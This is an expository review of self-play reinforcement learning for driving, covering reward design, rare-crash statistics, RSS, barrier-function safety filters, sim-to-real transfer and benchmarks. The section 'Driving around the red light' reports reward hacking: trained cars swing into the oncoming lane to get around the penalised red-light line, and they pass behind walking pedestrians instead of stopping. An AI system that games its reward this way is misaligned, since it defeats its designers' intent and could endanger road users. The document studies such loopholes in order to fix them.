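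People may take more risks in a simulator, where nobody gets hurt, so a trial like this would not replace supervised driving on real roads. It would also test the driving habits of only one place. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* adapts a driver to a new city by self-play on that city's map, without recordings of local drivers. A map shows which side of the road to use, but not how long local drivers wait before they push into a gap.

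## Can rewards alone teach safe driving?

A car can learn from recordings which habits people prefer, but a self-play driver learns safety mostly from its rewards. Rewards can fail to teach safe driving because they omit something the designers wanted, or because the worst crashes are too rare for a penalty to teach the car to avoid them.

### A self-play driver for the streets of Tartu

Laur Sisask, Ardi Tampuu and Tambet Matiisen at the University of Tartu in Estonia want to run a self-play driver on their city's roads. They describe their first attempt, modelled on Gigaflow, in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. They used the PufferDrive simulator with a detailed map of Tartu covering 436 kilometres of lanes. Each episode lasts 20 to 40 seconds, with 32 road users in a random 200-by-200-metre square of the city. Pedestrians cross the road on fixed paths.

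A car receives a reward of 0.25 for each waypoint it reaches, and waypoints lie about five seconds apart at the speed limit. A collision subtracts C·(1 + 0.1·v), where v is the car's speed in metres per second and C is a weight between 0 and 1 that the program draws at random for each car. Hitting the edge of the road brings a similar penalty, and crossing the stop line at a red light subtracts up to 1. Smaller terms cover comfort and position in the lane.

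The reward has no term for waiting at a stop or yield sign, because the map stores both signs as the same kind of line and the researchers did not want their car to stop at a yield sign on an empty road. It also has no term for letting pedestrians cross.

They trained two networks, each about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, for eight to ten days on one processor. One pools its observations much as Gigaflow does but also has a memory, and it gathered 630 years of driving. The other is a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. It has no memory, and it gathered only 57 years of driving because it runs more slowly.

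The table compares them with Gigaflow on three sets of CARLA routes. Each cell gives the driving score out of 100, which falls with every infraction, followed by the percentage of the route completed.

| CARLA routes | Pooling network | Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 1.0 testing routes | 30 / 56 | 29 / 84 | 93 / 97 |
| LAV | 27 / 52 | 17 / 80 | 99 / 99 |
| Longest6 | 18 / 36 | 23 / 67 | 92 / 99 |

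The transformer's low scores came mainly from mistakes other than crashes. In CARLA it lost many of its points at red lights and stop signs, and hit other vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow. Both networks also left their routes or got stuck. The researchers suspect that some of CARLA's tight turns were unlike anything in Tartu, whereas Gigaflow had trained on versions of CARLA's maps. In Waymax the transformer did collide more often, in 2.2 per cent of scenarios against Gigaflow's 0.43.

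### Driving around the red light

*Reward hacking* means collecting reward in a way the designers did not intend. In the Tartu simulator, a red light is a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction, and a car receives a penalty if it touches the line. The line does not cross the oncoming lane. The researchers inspected 110 red-light violations by the transformer in CARLA and found that in about 16 per cent the car had swung into the oncoming lane, driven around the end of the line and entered the junction without a penalty.

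The other 84 per cent are less alarming. In those cases the car had crossed the line before the light turned red. This is allowed in training, but CARLA counts it as a violation if the car has not yet fully entered the junction.

The stop-sign violations were similarly mixed. Of 117 in CARLA, 62 per cent happened where the car had no other vehicle to yield to. In another 24 per cent, the car yielded but stopped before or after the sign. In the remaining 14 per cent, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

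To test whether the cars used the stop lines, the researchers built 63 scenes in which a car on a side road and a car on the main road would collide if neither slowed down. The cars never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 per cent of the scenes, even though the stop line faced the side road. When the researchers hid the stop lines and ran the scenes again, the cars yielded differently in only one. The cars had learned to settle who goes first without the stop lines, which works only if the other driver does the same.

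At crossings, the transformer stopped for a waiting pedestrian in 39 per cent of 64 scenes. When the pedestrian was already walking, it stopped in 14 per cent, passed behind the pedestrian in 71 per cent and cut across in front in 15 per cent. The collision penalty depends only on contact, so a car that passes behind a walking pedestrian incurs no penalty and saves the time it would have spent stopping.

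The cars also depended on others to make room. Some pulled out to pass a vehicle, met oncoming traffic and braked, and then neither side moved again. Three of the transformer's 15 collisions with vehicles in CARLA happened while it was passing in the oncoming lane. *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a similar weakness in forced merging. The trained car had no collisions in 500 tests among cars that reacted to it, but about 15 in 500 among cars that held a constant speed. A car trained alone did no better among the constant-speed cars, so training cars together was not the cause.

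Designers can close some of these loopholes. The Tartu researchers suggest an extra penalty for driving through a junction on red and another for passing a waiting pedestrian. They have not found a general algorithm for deciding whether a car has properly yielded at a stop line, and would use human driving data for rules like that. They also expect larger networks and longer training to help. Gigaflow's record supports this, since it almost never ran a red light in CARLA even though the Tartu researchers believe its lights and penalties worked nearly the same way as theirs. But Gigaflow differed in its maps, network and training time, so the comparison cannot show which of these mattered.

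### A crash that happens once in a million times

A designer who finds a loophole can change the reward. Rare crashes are harder to deal with, because the car may learn the wrong behaviour even when the reward is correct. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) describes this problem for a car learning to overtake.

Suppose an overtaking manoeuvre earns a return between −1 and 1 if nothing goes wrong, and −r if it ends in a crash. If crashes happen with probability p, they lower the average return by p·r. A reckless driver never gives up on the manoeuvre and earns 1 each time, except for one crash in a million attempts. A careful driver never crashes but gives up one time in ten, earning 0 on those attempts and averaging 0.9. With r = 1,000, the reckless driver averages 0.999, so training reinforces reckless driving. The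 careful driver has the higher average only when p·r exceeds 0.1, which means a penalty above 100,000. The penalty has to be larger if giving up more often loses a larger share of the reward, and to cover every case r has to be well above 1/p.

A penalty that large makes the return very noisy. The variance is the average squared return minus the square of the average return. Crashes add p·r² to the first part, and everything else is small, so

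variance ≈ p·r²

If the crash penalty r is 1/p, where p is the probability of a crash, the variance of the return is 1/p. For one crash in a million attempts and a penalty of a million, the variance is a million and the standard deviation is 1,000, while the returns of two crash-free manoeuvres differ by at most 2. To estimate a driver's average return to within about 0.1, the program needs (1,000 / 0.1)² = 100 million attempts, about a hundred of which end in a crash. After a million attempts, there is a 37 per cent chance that it has recorded no crashes.

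The usual way to reduce noise is to subtract an estimate of the expected return, as a critic does. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this is not enough here, because the program would have to make that estimate from the same rare crashes. They conclude that the rules that prevent crashes must be kept outside the part of the system that learns.

The Tartu penalties are far below 1/p. At 10 metres per second, a car with the largest collision weight loses 2 for a crash. A manoeuvre that ends in a crash one time in a thousand therefore lowers its reward by 0.002 on average, less than one per cent of the reward for a waypoint. Some of the cars also lose all later rewards when they crash, but a thousandth of that loss is still small.

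### How much a trillion steps can help

Needing 100 million attempts was a serious objection in 2016 but is less serious now. An overtaking manoeuvre that lasts 25 seconds takes about 83 of Gigaflow's 0.3-second steps, so Gigaflow can simulate 100 million such manoeuvres in under two hours. Each round of training still needs fresh data, but Gigaflow's updates use batches of 256,000 records, and its advantage filtering gives surprising events a larger share of each batch. An event that occurs in one record in a million would appear in roughly one batch in four without the filter, and can appear about once per batch with it.

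Learners also do not have to wait for the rarest crashes. Early in training the cars crash constantly, and these crashes teach the critic that closing fast on a queue is dangerous. Later, a car that gets into the same situation and escapes still gets a low value estimate from the critic, which steers the policy away from that situation. Many crashes have warning signs like this, but the 2016 calculation treats a crash as coming without warning. The finished Gigaflow policy averaged 3 million kilometres between incidents when driving among copies of itself, and it was trained without a crash penalty of a million.

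The Tartu results also suggest that a larger penalty would not always help. Cars with a very low penalty weight for leaving the road left it more often, but raising the weight above 0.25 did not reduce the rate further. The researchers suspect that cars gain little from hitting the road edge once the penalty is more than trivial, so the remaining incidents look more like mistakes than like cars trading safety for speed.

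Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, put the rate of fatal accidents for human drivers at about one per million hours and propose that automated cars should aim for one per billion. Even Gigaflow's whole training run covers only about 83 million hours, so an accident that rare would occur, on average, less than once in ten such runs.

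A simulator as fast as Gigaflow could run a billion hours of test driving in about four months, but these tests would count only the kinds of crash that the simulator can produce.

### Setting a limit on crashes instead of a price

Designers who do not want to guess the right penalty can state how much danger they will accept. In *constrained* multi-agent reinforcement learning, each car i has a cost cᵢ as well as a reward, and the program solves

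maximise the average of Σ γᵗ·(r₁ + … + r_N), subject to: the average of Σ γᵗ·cᵢ ≤ dᵢ for every car i

where dᵢ is the limit. A common method adds κ·cᵢ to the penalties in each car's reward and adjusts κ during training. While the cost is above the limit κ rises, and when the cost falls below it κ comes down. In effect the program looks for the crash penalty itself.

This removes the guesswork but still requires a lot of data. If the cost is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, checking a limit of one crash in a million attempts to within 10 per cent takes about 100 million attempts. A practical solution is to assign a cost to near misses as well.

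*CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) sets a limit on cost for cars merging from a motorway ramp, on the same 520-metre road that Chen and colleagues used. One term in the cost grows as the time to collision with the car ahead or behind shrinks, so the cost rises long before a crash. After each update, the program estimates the new policy's cost. If the estimate is within the limit, with some margin to spare, the program accepts the update. Otherwise it looks for the smallest change to the policy that meets the limit, and if it finds none it keeps the old policy. Each car acts on its own observation of up to four vehicles within 150 metres.

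In the densest traffic, with eight to ten vehicles, Teng and colleagues' method got all the ramp cars to merge without a collision in 31 per cent of test episodes, compared with 18.67 per cent for the best of the seven other methods. Its crash rate was 56 per cent lower than the best rival's. But many of the remaining episodes ended with neither a crash nor a completed merge, because a car that stops at the end of the ramp stays within the cost limit while blocking the ramp.

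The constraint limits only the average cost, so a policy can satisfy it and still crash occasionally. Teng and colleagues say their guarantee holds only if the cost estimates are accurate, and they do not prove that the estimates are.

### A following distance that rules out hitting the car ahead

In 2016, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed dividing driving decisions between a learned policy and a planner that does not learn. The policy sets a target speed, a position across the lanes, and whether to give way to, go ahead of or keep clear of each nearby vehicle. The planner then finds the path for the next second that best fits these goals without leaving the road or coming too close to where it predicts another vehicle will be. The researchers demonstrated the design on a stretch where traffic from both sides has to swap lanes, but gave no crash statistics.

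Their 2017 paper defines the hard limits more exactly, in a model called *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS). RSS is meant to keep a car from causing accidents. It is not meant to prevent every accident, because a car in the middle lane of a motorway cannot stop the cars around it from swerving into it. Its five rules require a car to avoid hitting the car ahead, not cut in recklessly, treat right of way as something others give, take care where the view is limited, and avoid an accident whenever it can do so without causing another.

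The rule for the car ahead becomes a formula. Suppose the front car, at speed v_f, suddenly brakes as hard as anyone can reasonably expect, at a rate b_max. The rear car, at speed v_r, takes a time ρ to respond, and in the worst case it is still accelerating at rate a during that time. Then it brakes at a rate of at least b_min until it stops. The safe distance follows in four steps:

1. During the response time the rear car covers v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² and reaches the speed v_r + a·ρ.
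2. While braking, it covers another (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min).
3. The front car covers v_f² / (2·b_max) before it stops.
4. The gap must be at least the rear car's total distance minus the front car's, or zero if that is negative.

The rear car brakes more gently than the front one, so once their speeds are equal, the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped. It is therefore enough to check the gap at the start and at the end.

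Suppose one car follows another, both at 20 metres a second (72 kilometres an hour). The rear car accelerates at 3 metres per second squared during its response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, while the front car brakes at 8. The rear car covers 10 + 0.375 = 10.4 metres before it brakes, reaching 21.5 metres a second, and then 21.5² / 8 = 57.8 metres while it brakes. The front car covers 20² / 16 = 25 metres. The safe distance is 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres.

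If the gap falls below this distance, the rear car may move freely within the acceleration limit during the response time, but must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the car ahead. With several vehicles nearby, the car calculates a limit for each and follows the strictest. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a machine-checked proof of the rule for cars following one another and extends it to program code.

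The proof depends on b_max, the hardest the car ahead is assumed to brake. A car can measure its distance from the car ahead and both speeds with its own sensors, but not how hard the car ahead can brake. If that car brakes harder than assumed, the guarantee fails. Setting b_max very high avoids this, but cars must then leave larger gaps. The table applies the formula to cars 4.6 metres long travelling at 20 metres a second.

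| Assumed braking of the front car | Braking the rear car commits to | Safe gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 7 m/s² | 18 m | 3,130 |
| 8 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 43 m | 1,510 |
| 10 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 48 m | 1,360 |
| Stops instantly | 4 m/s² | 68 m | 990 |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these numbers because the numbers determine what drivers may assume about one another. An automated car with quick reactions and strong brakes could leave a smaller gap than a human driver, as in the first row.

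### Filters built from barrier functions

A *control barrier function* h turns a traffic situation into one number, which is zero or more when the situation is safe and negative when it is not. For two cars it could be the distance between them minus a minimum clearance. A filter between the policy and the car's controls uses it at every step:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The filter predicts how h will change if the car takes it.
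3. If h(next) ≥ (1 − λ)·h(now), the action goes through unchanged.
4. If not, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the closest action that satisfies the inequality.

λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0.5, the margin may shrink by at most half in one step, so it never drops below zero as long as step 4 has a solution.

Often no action satisfies the filter's rule. Suppose a car is approaching a stationary one at 20 metres per second, and each time step is 0.1 seconds. The car covers 2 metres per step, so with λ = 0.5 the rule allows it to keep its speed until the gap is 4 metres. But a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 33 metres to stop, so by the time the filter intervenes, no action can satisfy the rule.

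Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, fix this by measuring the margin later. Their filter computes what would happen if every vehicle braked fully from now on while steering along its route, and takes the smallest margin along the way. In the example this is the gap minus 33 metres. The margin still shrinks by 2 metres per step, so the same rule now requires the car to slow down at a gap of about 37 metres. Full braking always satisfies the rule, so the filter always has at least one action to choose.

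When two cars approach each other, the filter splits the permitted shrinkage between them, giving more of it to a car heading towards the other. Each car can then compute its own action without waiting for the other's decision. It still needs the other car's position, speed and route, which every car broadcasts at each step.

Xu and colleagues tested the filter on policies from an early stage of training, which they chose because those policies crashed often. They simulated sixteen cars on a roundabout and twelve at a junction without traffic lights, both copied from real roads in Aachen, over 60 runs of one simulated minute each. "Emergency braking" counts how often the system fell back on full braking.

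| Safety layer | Collisions per km | Emergency braking per 1,000 decisions | Cars reaching their exit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | – | 0.87 |
| Barrier that looks one step ahead | 0.61 | – | 0.91 |
| Best one-step barrier from earlier work | 0.25 | – | 1.12 |
| Shield that replaces unsafe actions with full braking | 0 | 65.7 | 1.18 |
| Barrier that looks ahead to a full stop | 0 | 3.3 | 1.20 |

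Here the filter made traffic faster, because a car that crashed had to start again elsewhere. The calculation took about 13 milliseconds per step, well within the 100 available.

In the same experiments, Xu and colleagues trained 30 policies to completion with three different safety rewards and ran them without a filter. The usual kind of reward, which penalises a short time to collision, led to 0.86 collisions per kilometre on the roads where the policies had trained. A reward based on the look-ahead barrier reduced this to 0.05. On the other map, which these policies had never driven, the barrier reward cut the rate by only about half, from 1.27 to 0.59. Each policy trained for about two million simulator steps on a single map, so these results do not show what a better reward could do at Gigaflow's scale.

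The choice of barrier in the reward matters a good deal. In *Beyond Safety Filtering*, Xu and Alrifaee (2026) trained cars with a one-step barrier reward at a four-way junction and found that it worked better than two hand-designed rewards and was easier to tune. In the later experiments, on more realistic maps, the one-step reward led to 0.71 collisions per kilometre, hardly better than the time-to-collision reward.

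A filter can also help the policy learn. When Xu and colleagues kept the filter running during further training and penalised the policy for every correction, its collision rate when driving without the filter fell from 0.89 to 0.04 per kilometre. The cars did not crash during this training.

### What a safety layer costs in traffic

Other tests show a clearer drawback. *Differentiable Model Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Mobility at Urban Intersections* (Song, 2026) tested up to ten cars and fifteen slow delivery robots at a CARLA junction without traffic lights. All the drivers learned with MAPPO, the version of PPO with a central critic, but handled safety differently.

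| Method | Collisions | Reached the goal | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra protection | 18.5% | 25.4% | 12.5 s |
| Added penalties for coming too close | 11.2% | 52.3% | 14.8 s |
| Ban on any action predicted to cause a crash | 7.1% | 61.5% | 18.2 s |
| Learned correction of each action | 4.8% | 81.6% | 14.2 s |

The ban assumes that everyone else keeps a constant speed, so cars often stop where slowing down would have been enough. The learned correction instead uses one network to predict the next second of traffic and another to estimate how dangerous it is, then adjusts the car's action to reduce the danger. It delayed cars less than the ban and prevented more crashes. But both networks learned from simulated data, so the method carries no guarantee, and a collision rate of nearly 5 per cent is far from safe.

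In several other studies, cars crashed less but were delayed or missed manoeuvres. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic* (2026) let a car change lanes to join a platoon only if the time to collision was at least two seconds. Collisions fell almost to zero, but the cars abandoned the manoeuvre. The filter in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) was tested in 100 cases each with three, four and five vehicles. It prevented every collision, whereas the driver without it crashed in 4, 12 and 15 cases respectively. It also intervened when no crash would have followed. The trade-off may be smaller for lane changes on an open road. *Safe and Efficient CAV Lane Changing using Decentralised Safety Shields* (2025) reports no crashes in 100 test episodes at either of two traffic levels. Average speed with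 the shield was 2.4 per cent higher than without it in light traffic and differed by 0.78 metres a second in moderate traffic.

### Who has to cooperate

These methods need different information on the road, and they rely on other drivers to different degrees.

| Method | What the car needs on the road | What it assumes about other drivers | What it promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties in the reward | Its own observation | They behave much as in training | Fewer crashes on average |
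| Constrained training, as in *CARGO* | Its own observation | They behave much as in training | An average cost below the limit, if the estimates are right |
| RSS following distance | Measured distances and speeds | They brake no harder than assumed and do not reverse | No collision with the car ahead |
| Song's learned correction | Its own sensors | They behave much as in training | Nothing certain |
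| Look-ahead barrier of Xu and colleagues | Radio reports of every nearby car's position, speed and route | They all run the same filter, and messages arrive without delay | No collisions in the simulated model |

The strongest safety guarantee therefore requires the most cooperation from other vehicles. Xu and colleagues tested their filter by replacing all 1,264 vehicles in recordings from a German roundabout with filtered cars. These covered the same 115 kilometres without a collision and cut the median trip from 12.0 seconds to 10.3, saving nearly all of that time at the entrance. Human drivers had an even chance of entering ahead of a car already on the roundabout when it was 3.9 seconds away, while the filtered cars had an even chance at 1.4 seconds.

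The filter does not account for right of way, so a car may pull out in front of another, which then has to brake. This is safe when the second car runs the same filter and has received the first car's route, but the proof would not apply if a person were driving the second car. The recordings contained no pedestrians or cyclists, and Xu and colleagues leave traffic with human drivers to later work. Their cars also changed acceleration about four times as sharply as the human drivers had.

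The RSS following distance requires much less of other vehicles and needs no radio, so it is the easier rule to use in today's traffic. But even this rule covers only vehicles that the car has detected. To protect the car waiting behind the parked van, a designer has to assume that an oncoming car is about to appear at the edge of the waiting car's view, travelling at the speed limit. If the turn takes 3.8 seconds and the limit is 50 kilometres an hour, the waiting car needs a clear view of about 53 metres of the oncoming lane before it may go. If it can't see that far, it has to creep forward until it can.

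## Do results in simulation carry over to real roads?

Almost all the safety results for driving policies trained by self-play come from simulators. Even the proofs behind safety filters hold only for cars that brake and steer as the formulas assume. There is little evidence from physical cars, and most of it concerns policies that were not trained by self-play.

### Three million simulated kilometres

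In long test drives inside Gigaflow, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues counted at most one incident (a collision or a departure from the road) per 3 million kilometres. For reference, they cite about one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres for American drivers and about one crash per 24,800 kilometres for ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco.

The human crash rate for ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco is 33 times the police-reported rate, because many minor collisions are never reported to police and the ride-hailing drivers work in dense city traffic. Gigaflow simulates city-like roads and counts any overlap between two vehicles, however slight, so the San Francisco rate is the closer match. By that measure, the simulated driver looks about 120 times as safe as a human driver.

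But the test was far easier than driving in San Francisco. Every road user ran the same policy, with reward settings that put safety first, so no driver was drunk or distracted. A human driver's record includes crashes that other people caused. For the test, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also reduced the random noise that disturbs the cars' movements in training and let the cars choose actions more often. The simulator supplied the positions of nearby road users directly, whereas a real car has to work these out from its sensors and may miss a pedestrian.

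*Pictura* (Yin, Ramzi and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt Gigaflow's simulated world and trained one driver on exact object lists for 50 billion steps, a twentieth of Gigaflow's training. In medium traffic, the driver covered about 34 kilometres per infraction, roughly 90,000 times less than Gigaflow's figure. Shorter training explains part of the difference, and the newer test also counts red-light violations. Nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from driving skill without giving both drivers the same test.

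Cusumano-Towner and colleagues do not present their figure as a forecast for real roads. They write that researchers will have to model sensing much more closely and apply methods for moving policies out of simulation before claiming anything about self-play in the physical world.

### From object lists to camera images

A self-play driver trained on a list of nearby objects can use the same kind of list in a real car, where perception software detects road users and estimates their positions. The alternative is to train a single network that turns camera images into a planned path. This network can use details that the list omits, such as which way a pedestrian is looking, but it is large and slow, which makes it hard to run for the billions of steps that self-play needs.

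Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, get around the cost with a simulator called Gigapixel, which appeared in June 2026. It draws a simplified view of the road for each car, at about 50,000 steps a second on one processor. A trillion steps would take more than seven months at that speed, so most of the learning happens without images:

1. A teacher learns by self-play from exact object lists, as in Gigaflow, with random reward weights. It has only 2.7 million parameters and trains for 25 billion steps on road layouts from nuPlan.
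2. A student with a much larger network then drives every vehicle in the simulator. It receives drawn images in which road users are boxes, lane lines are flat strips and traffic lights are small spheres.
3. At each situation the student gets into, the program makes a copy of the simulator and lets the teacher drive all the vehicles onwards in the copy. The student learns to produce the teacher's path for each vehicle from that vehicle's images. This takes 150 million steps.
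4. The student then learns to handle real photographs. Rowe and colleagues pair each photograph from a recorded drive with a drawing of the same moment, and adjust the network until both give the same result.

For the last step, they divide the student into a part that processes images and a part that plans. The image part turns a picture into a list of numbers, E, and the planning part turns E into a path. The planning part stays fixed, and the image part learns to minimise

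loss = (difference between the two planned paths) + λ·|E_photo − E_drawing|²

The second term penalizes differences between the numbers computed from the photograph and those computed from the drawing, so the planner receives the kind of input it learned from in simulation.

Rowe and colleagues tested the result on HUGSIM, a benchmark that turns recorded streets into 3D scenes and renders photorealistic images as the car moves through them. A simple version of their student scored 33.2. Without the second term it scored 18.5, and when the planning part could change as well it scored 15.8. Letting the student drive all the cars helped a little, since a student that learned the same way but controlled only one car scored 30.1. A student that only copied recorded examples of the teacher's driving scored 18.6.

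The teacher still has more information than the student. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that the student may not be able to work out the teacher's action when something blocks the student's view, as with the parked van. The drawings also leave out debris, weather and lighting. Although no human path serves as a target, the paired photographs come from recorded drives in which every object has already been located.

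*TerraTransfer* (2026) trains a teacher by self-play in TerraZero, then trains a camera network to match the teacher's internal representation.

### Self-play on drawn images

Yin and colleagues aim to train a driver without a better-informed teacher. Their simulator renders four 96-by-54-pixel camera images for each car, fast enough for PPO to train the driver directly on them. Training ran for 50 billion steps, or about 35 million kilometres of driving. The actor and critic share a network that receives only the images, the car's own state and its style settings, so neither gets information about cars the cameras can't see.

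In 16 scenes, researchers deleted nearby road users one at a time, 88,000 times in all, and measured how the driver's braking changed. Deleting a completely hidden road user made no difference to the camera-trained driver, but it did change the braking of a driver trained on object lists.

Each driver also took over the same car as it approached a blind corner with an oncoming vehicle behind it. Over hundreds of trials, the camera-trained driver approached more slowly and was further from the hidden vehicle when it came into view. At similar corners with nothing behind them, the list-trained driver sped up because its list showed that the road was clear, while the camera-trained driver stayed just as cautious. This is the most direct evidence so far that hiding what a real van would hide in the simulator produces more suitable habits, at least for blocked views.

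In medium traffic on the CARLA maps, the camera-trained driver had a higher rate of at-fault collisions than the driver with the full list (0.060 against 0.043) and a higher rate of red-light violations (0.058 against 0.009). Yin and colleagues suggest that traffic lights cover too few pixels in such small images.

The order reversed on road layouts from the Waymo recordings, where the camera-trained driver reached its goal 86 per cent of the time, against 72 per cent for the driver with the full object list. It also collided less than half as often. The simulator draws both sets of roads in the same style, so the images changed little, while the distances and speeds in the object lists changed more. But these scenes had no traffic lights, and the other cars were copies of the driver under test. Yin and colleagues leave real photographs to future work, so their driver has no score on NAVSIM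 or HUGSIM.

### A teacher's paths as labels for real photographs

Xiaomi's electric-car division published *DriveZero* in September 2026. Its camera-only student never drives in a simulator while it learns. Instead, it learns from a teacher trained with reinforcement learning, which took about 21 hours on 96 processors. Each moment in a recorded drive has both photographs and an object list. The teacher starts from the object list and drives for four seconds, and the student learns to produce the same path from the photographs.

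On NAVSIM's general test, a small version of the student scored slightly lower when trained on the teacher's paths alone (93.61) than on human-driven paths (93.92). But the teacher can also generate paths to different destinations from the same starting point, which no recording contains. With those paths added, the student scored 94.41.

For these results, only the teacher was learning, while the other vehicles followed recordings or rules. In a separate comparison, the best of four self-play versions averaged 93.11 on nuPlan, against 93.01 for the teacher that learned alone. *DriveZero* attributes the small difference to the benchmark, where the surrounding cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model and so do not reward skill at dealing with more natural drivers. That may be right, but it also means that DriveZero's scores are evidence for reinforcement learning and not for self-play.

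NAVSIM simulates one planned path for a few seconds and scores its safety, progress and comfort. Its hard set, navhard, has 244 real scenes and 4,164 synthetic ones in which the car starts slightly off the recorded path. The table compares driving systems on navhard and HUGSIM. DrivoR is the network that Gigapixel's student uses, here trained by imitating human drivers. "Extra scenes" are simulated ones from *SIMSCALE* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025), which moved the car up to 2 metres sideways or 20 metres along the road and rendered what its cameras would have recorded.

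| Driver | Source of the paths it learned | Extra scenes | navhard | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | People | No | 48.3 | 35.7 |
| DrivoR | People, plus simulated examples | Yes | 54.7 | 38.1 |
| Gigapixel | Self-play teacher | No | 50.1 | 38.5 |
| DriveZero | Teacher that learned alone | No | 51.5 | 39.4 |
| DriveZero | Teacher that learned alone | Yes | 57.1 | 46.6 |

With the same network and no extra scenes, training on the self-play teacher's paths instead of human ones improved results by 1.8 points on navhard and 2.8 on HUGSIM. Adding the simulated scenes to DrivoR raised its navhard score by 6.4 points, so practice at recovering from unusual positions mattered more on navhard than the choice of teacher. DriveZero and Gigapixel also use different image networks, so the small gap between them is hard to interpret.

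Gigapixel's car scored lower than DrivoR (21.6 against 32.5) in HUGSIM's most extreme scenes, where other vehicles try to cause a crash. Rowe and colleagues found that DrivoR tends to drive fast enough to escape, while Gigapixel's car gives way and gets stuck. But across the whole test, DrivoR's average collision speed was 5.3 metres a second and Gigapixel's was 2.0, so the higher-scoring car can be the more dangerous one.

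The same caution applies to DriveZero's most striking result. On NAVSIM's general test it scored 95.3 with the extra scenes, above the 94.8 scored by the people who drove the recorded cars. DriveZero scored higher because it made more progress, 92.5 against 87.5. But it scored 99.2 for avoiding at-fault collisions, while the human drivers scored 100. A car that causes a collision in even a small fraction of four-second scenes is far from ready to drive alone.

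### What rebuilt streets cannot test

According to *Making Progress Measurable* (KE:SAI, 2026), the NAVSIM benchmark simulates a driving model's planned path without replanning and uses synthetic images generated before the test begins. A model can also score well even if it needs far more memory than a car's computer has or takes too long to produce a plan. KE:SAI and its partners therefore launched the AlpaSim challenge in September 2026. Its simulator renders new images after every action, models must fit within 16 gigabytes of memory, and the target is a new plan every tenth of a second. The hidden test scenes come from ten countries.

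AlpaSim and HUGSIM still depend on recordings, and can render a street convincingly only from positions near the original car's path. Tian and colleagues discard blocks of street that their software rebuilds poorly. This is sensible for training, but a test that did the same could leave out the glare, spray and darkness that cause problems for real cameras. A cyclist the original car never recorded cannot ride out from behind a van unless somebody adds them. The surrounding cars follow recordings or formulas, so the test cannot show how people would respond to an unfamiliar driver.

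Benchmarks can discourage preparation for real roads. The nuPlan score doesn't count red-light violations, and the published DriveZero teacher has no red-light term in its reward. Adding one in a separate experiment cut violations from 3.88 to 2.03 per cent but lowered the score on all six sets of test scenes. Similarly, the self-play version that did best on nuPlan had trained without three disturbances found on real roads: random gaps in its record of other cars' movements, noise in the vehicle physics and sudden braking by the car ahead. Training with them lowered the average score by less than a point.

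### A hundred cars on a Tennessee motorway

As of 2023, the largest field test of automated vehicles meant to smooth traffic was held in November 2022 on Interstate 24 near Nashville. According to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), more than 60 researchers sent out 100 cars during five morning rush hours. They had trained more than 150 drivers, who supervised the automation. Cameras on poles recorded the traffic.

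The goal was to smooth out stop-and-go waves. When one driver brakes, the next brakes a little harder, until cars further back stop. An automated car can absorb the wave by leaving a gap and driving at a steady speed. If the traffic ahead alternates between 20 seconds at 15 metres a second and 20 seconds at a standstill, a car that holds 7.5 metres a second never has to stop. But it needs up to 150 metres of room ahead, and other drivers may move into that space.

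The learned controllers were trained one car at a time, according to *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lee, Bayen and colleagues, 2024). One such controller, described in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), learned from speeds recorded on real roads and received information about traffic further ahead by telemetry. In simulations of large traffic waves, it saved more than 15 per cent of fuel. A summary of the Berkeley team's account, *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), describes controllers that need only basic sensor inputs and work with standard adaptive cruise control. It reports energy savings of 15 to 20 per cent around the controlled cars on the real motorway.

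The real savings were about as large as the simulated ones, which is encouraging. But the team tested several controllers that week, and some involved no learning. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) reports that a single car with a hand-designed controller broke up a traffic wave. The automated cars made up about 1 to 3 per cent of the traffic. They also had a much easier job than a robotaxi, because they managed speed on a motorway, did not have to decide who goes first at a junction, and had a person ready to take over.

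*Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) describes the use of multi-agent learning on a real motorway, where the agents set variable speed limits but did not drive cars.

### Noise, random physics and small cars

The same paper reviews earlier trials on scaled-down roads. In one, researchers trained two policies for a roundabout in simulation and ran them on small vehicles without further training. The policy trained with random noise in its observations and commands cut travel time by 5 per cent compared with the other. In a follow-up, a policy trained against an adversary that looked for the most harmful disturbances did better still. Random noise produces such disturbances only by chance.

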